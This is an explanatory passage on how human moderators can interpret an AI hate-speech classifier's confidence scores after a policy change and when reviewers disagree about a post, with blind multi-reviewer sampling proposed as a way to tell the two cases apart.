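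A policy change can also make a moderator's experience out of date, even if the AI and the posts stay the same. Suppose 90 of every 100 posts marked 90% break the rules, and the company then decides to allow a type of insult that appears in 20 of those 90. Only 70 of the 100 now break the rules. By the earlier calculation, a moderator would need about 24 outcomes in that band to notice the change. But appeals against older removals may keep arriving for weeks, and the moderator can't use rulings that apply the old policy to judge how accurate the score is under the new one.

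Some posts may have no agreed answer, so a score of 60% for hate speech can mean two different things. Perhaps 60 of every 100 posts with that score clearly break the rules and 40 clearly don't, but the AI can't tell them apart. Or perhaps reviewers disagree about every one of these posts, with 60% of reviewers in favour of removing it. A moderator who sees only one ruling per post couldn't distinguish the two cases, because about 60 of the 100 rulings would favour removal in both.

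If the AI has missed something a person can see, the moderator should read the post more carefully. If reviewers disagree about what the rule means, careful reading will not help, and she may need a clearer policy or a decision from a senior colleague. The company could find out which is true by having several people judge the same sample of posts without seeing the score or each other's answers. It could then tell moderators where the AI tends to be wrong and where reviewers disagree.
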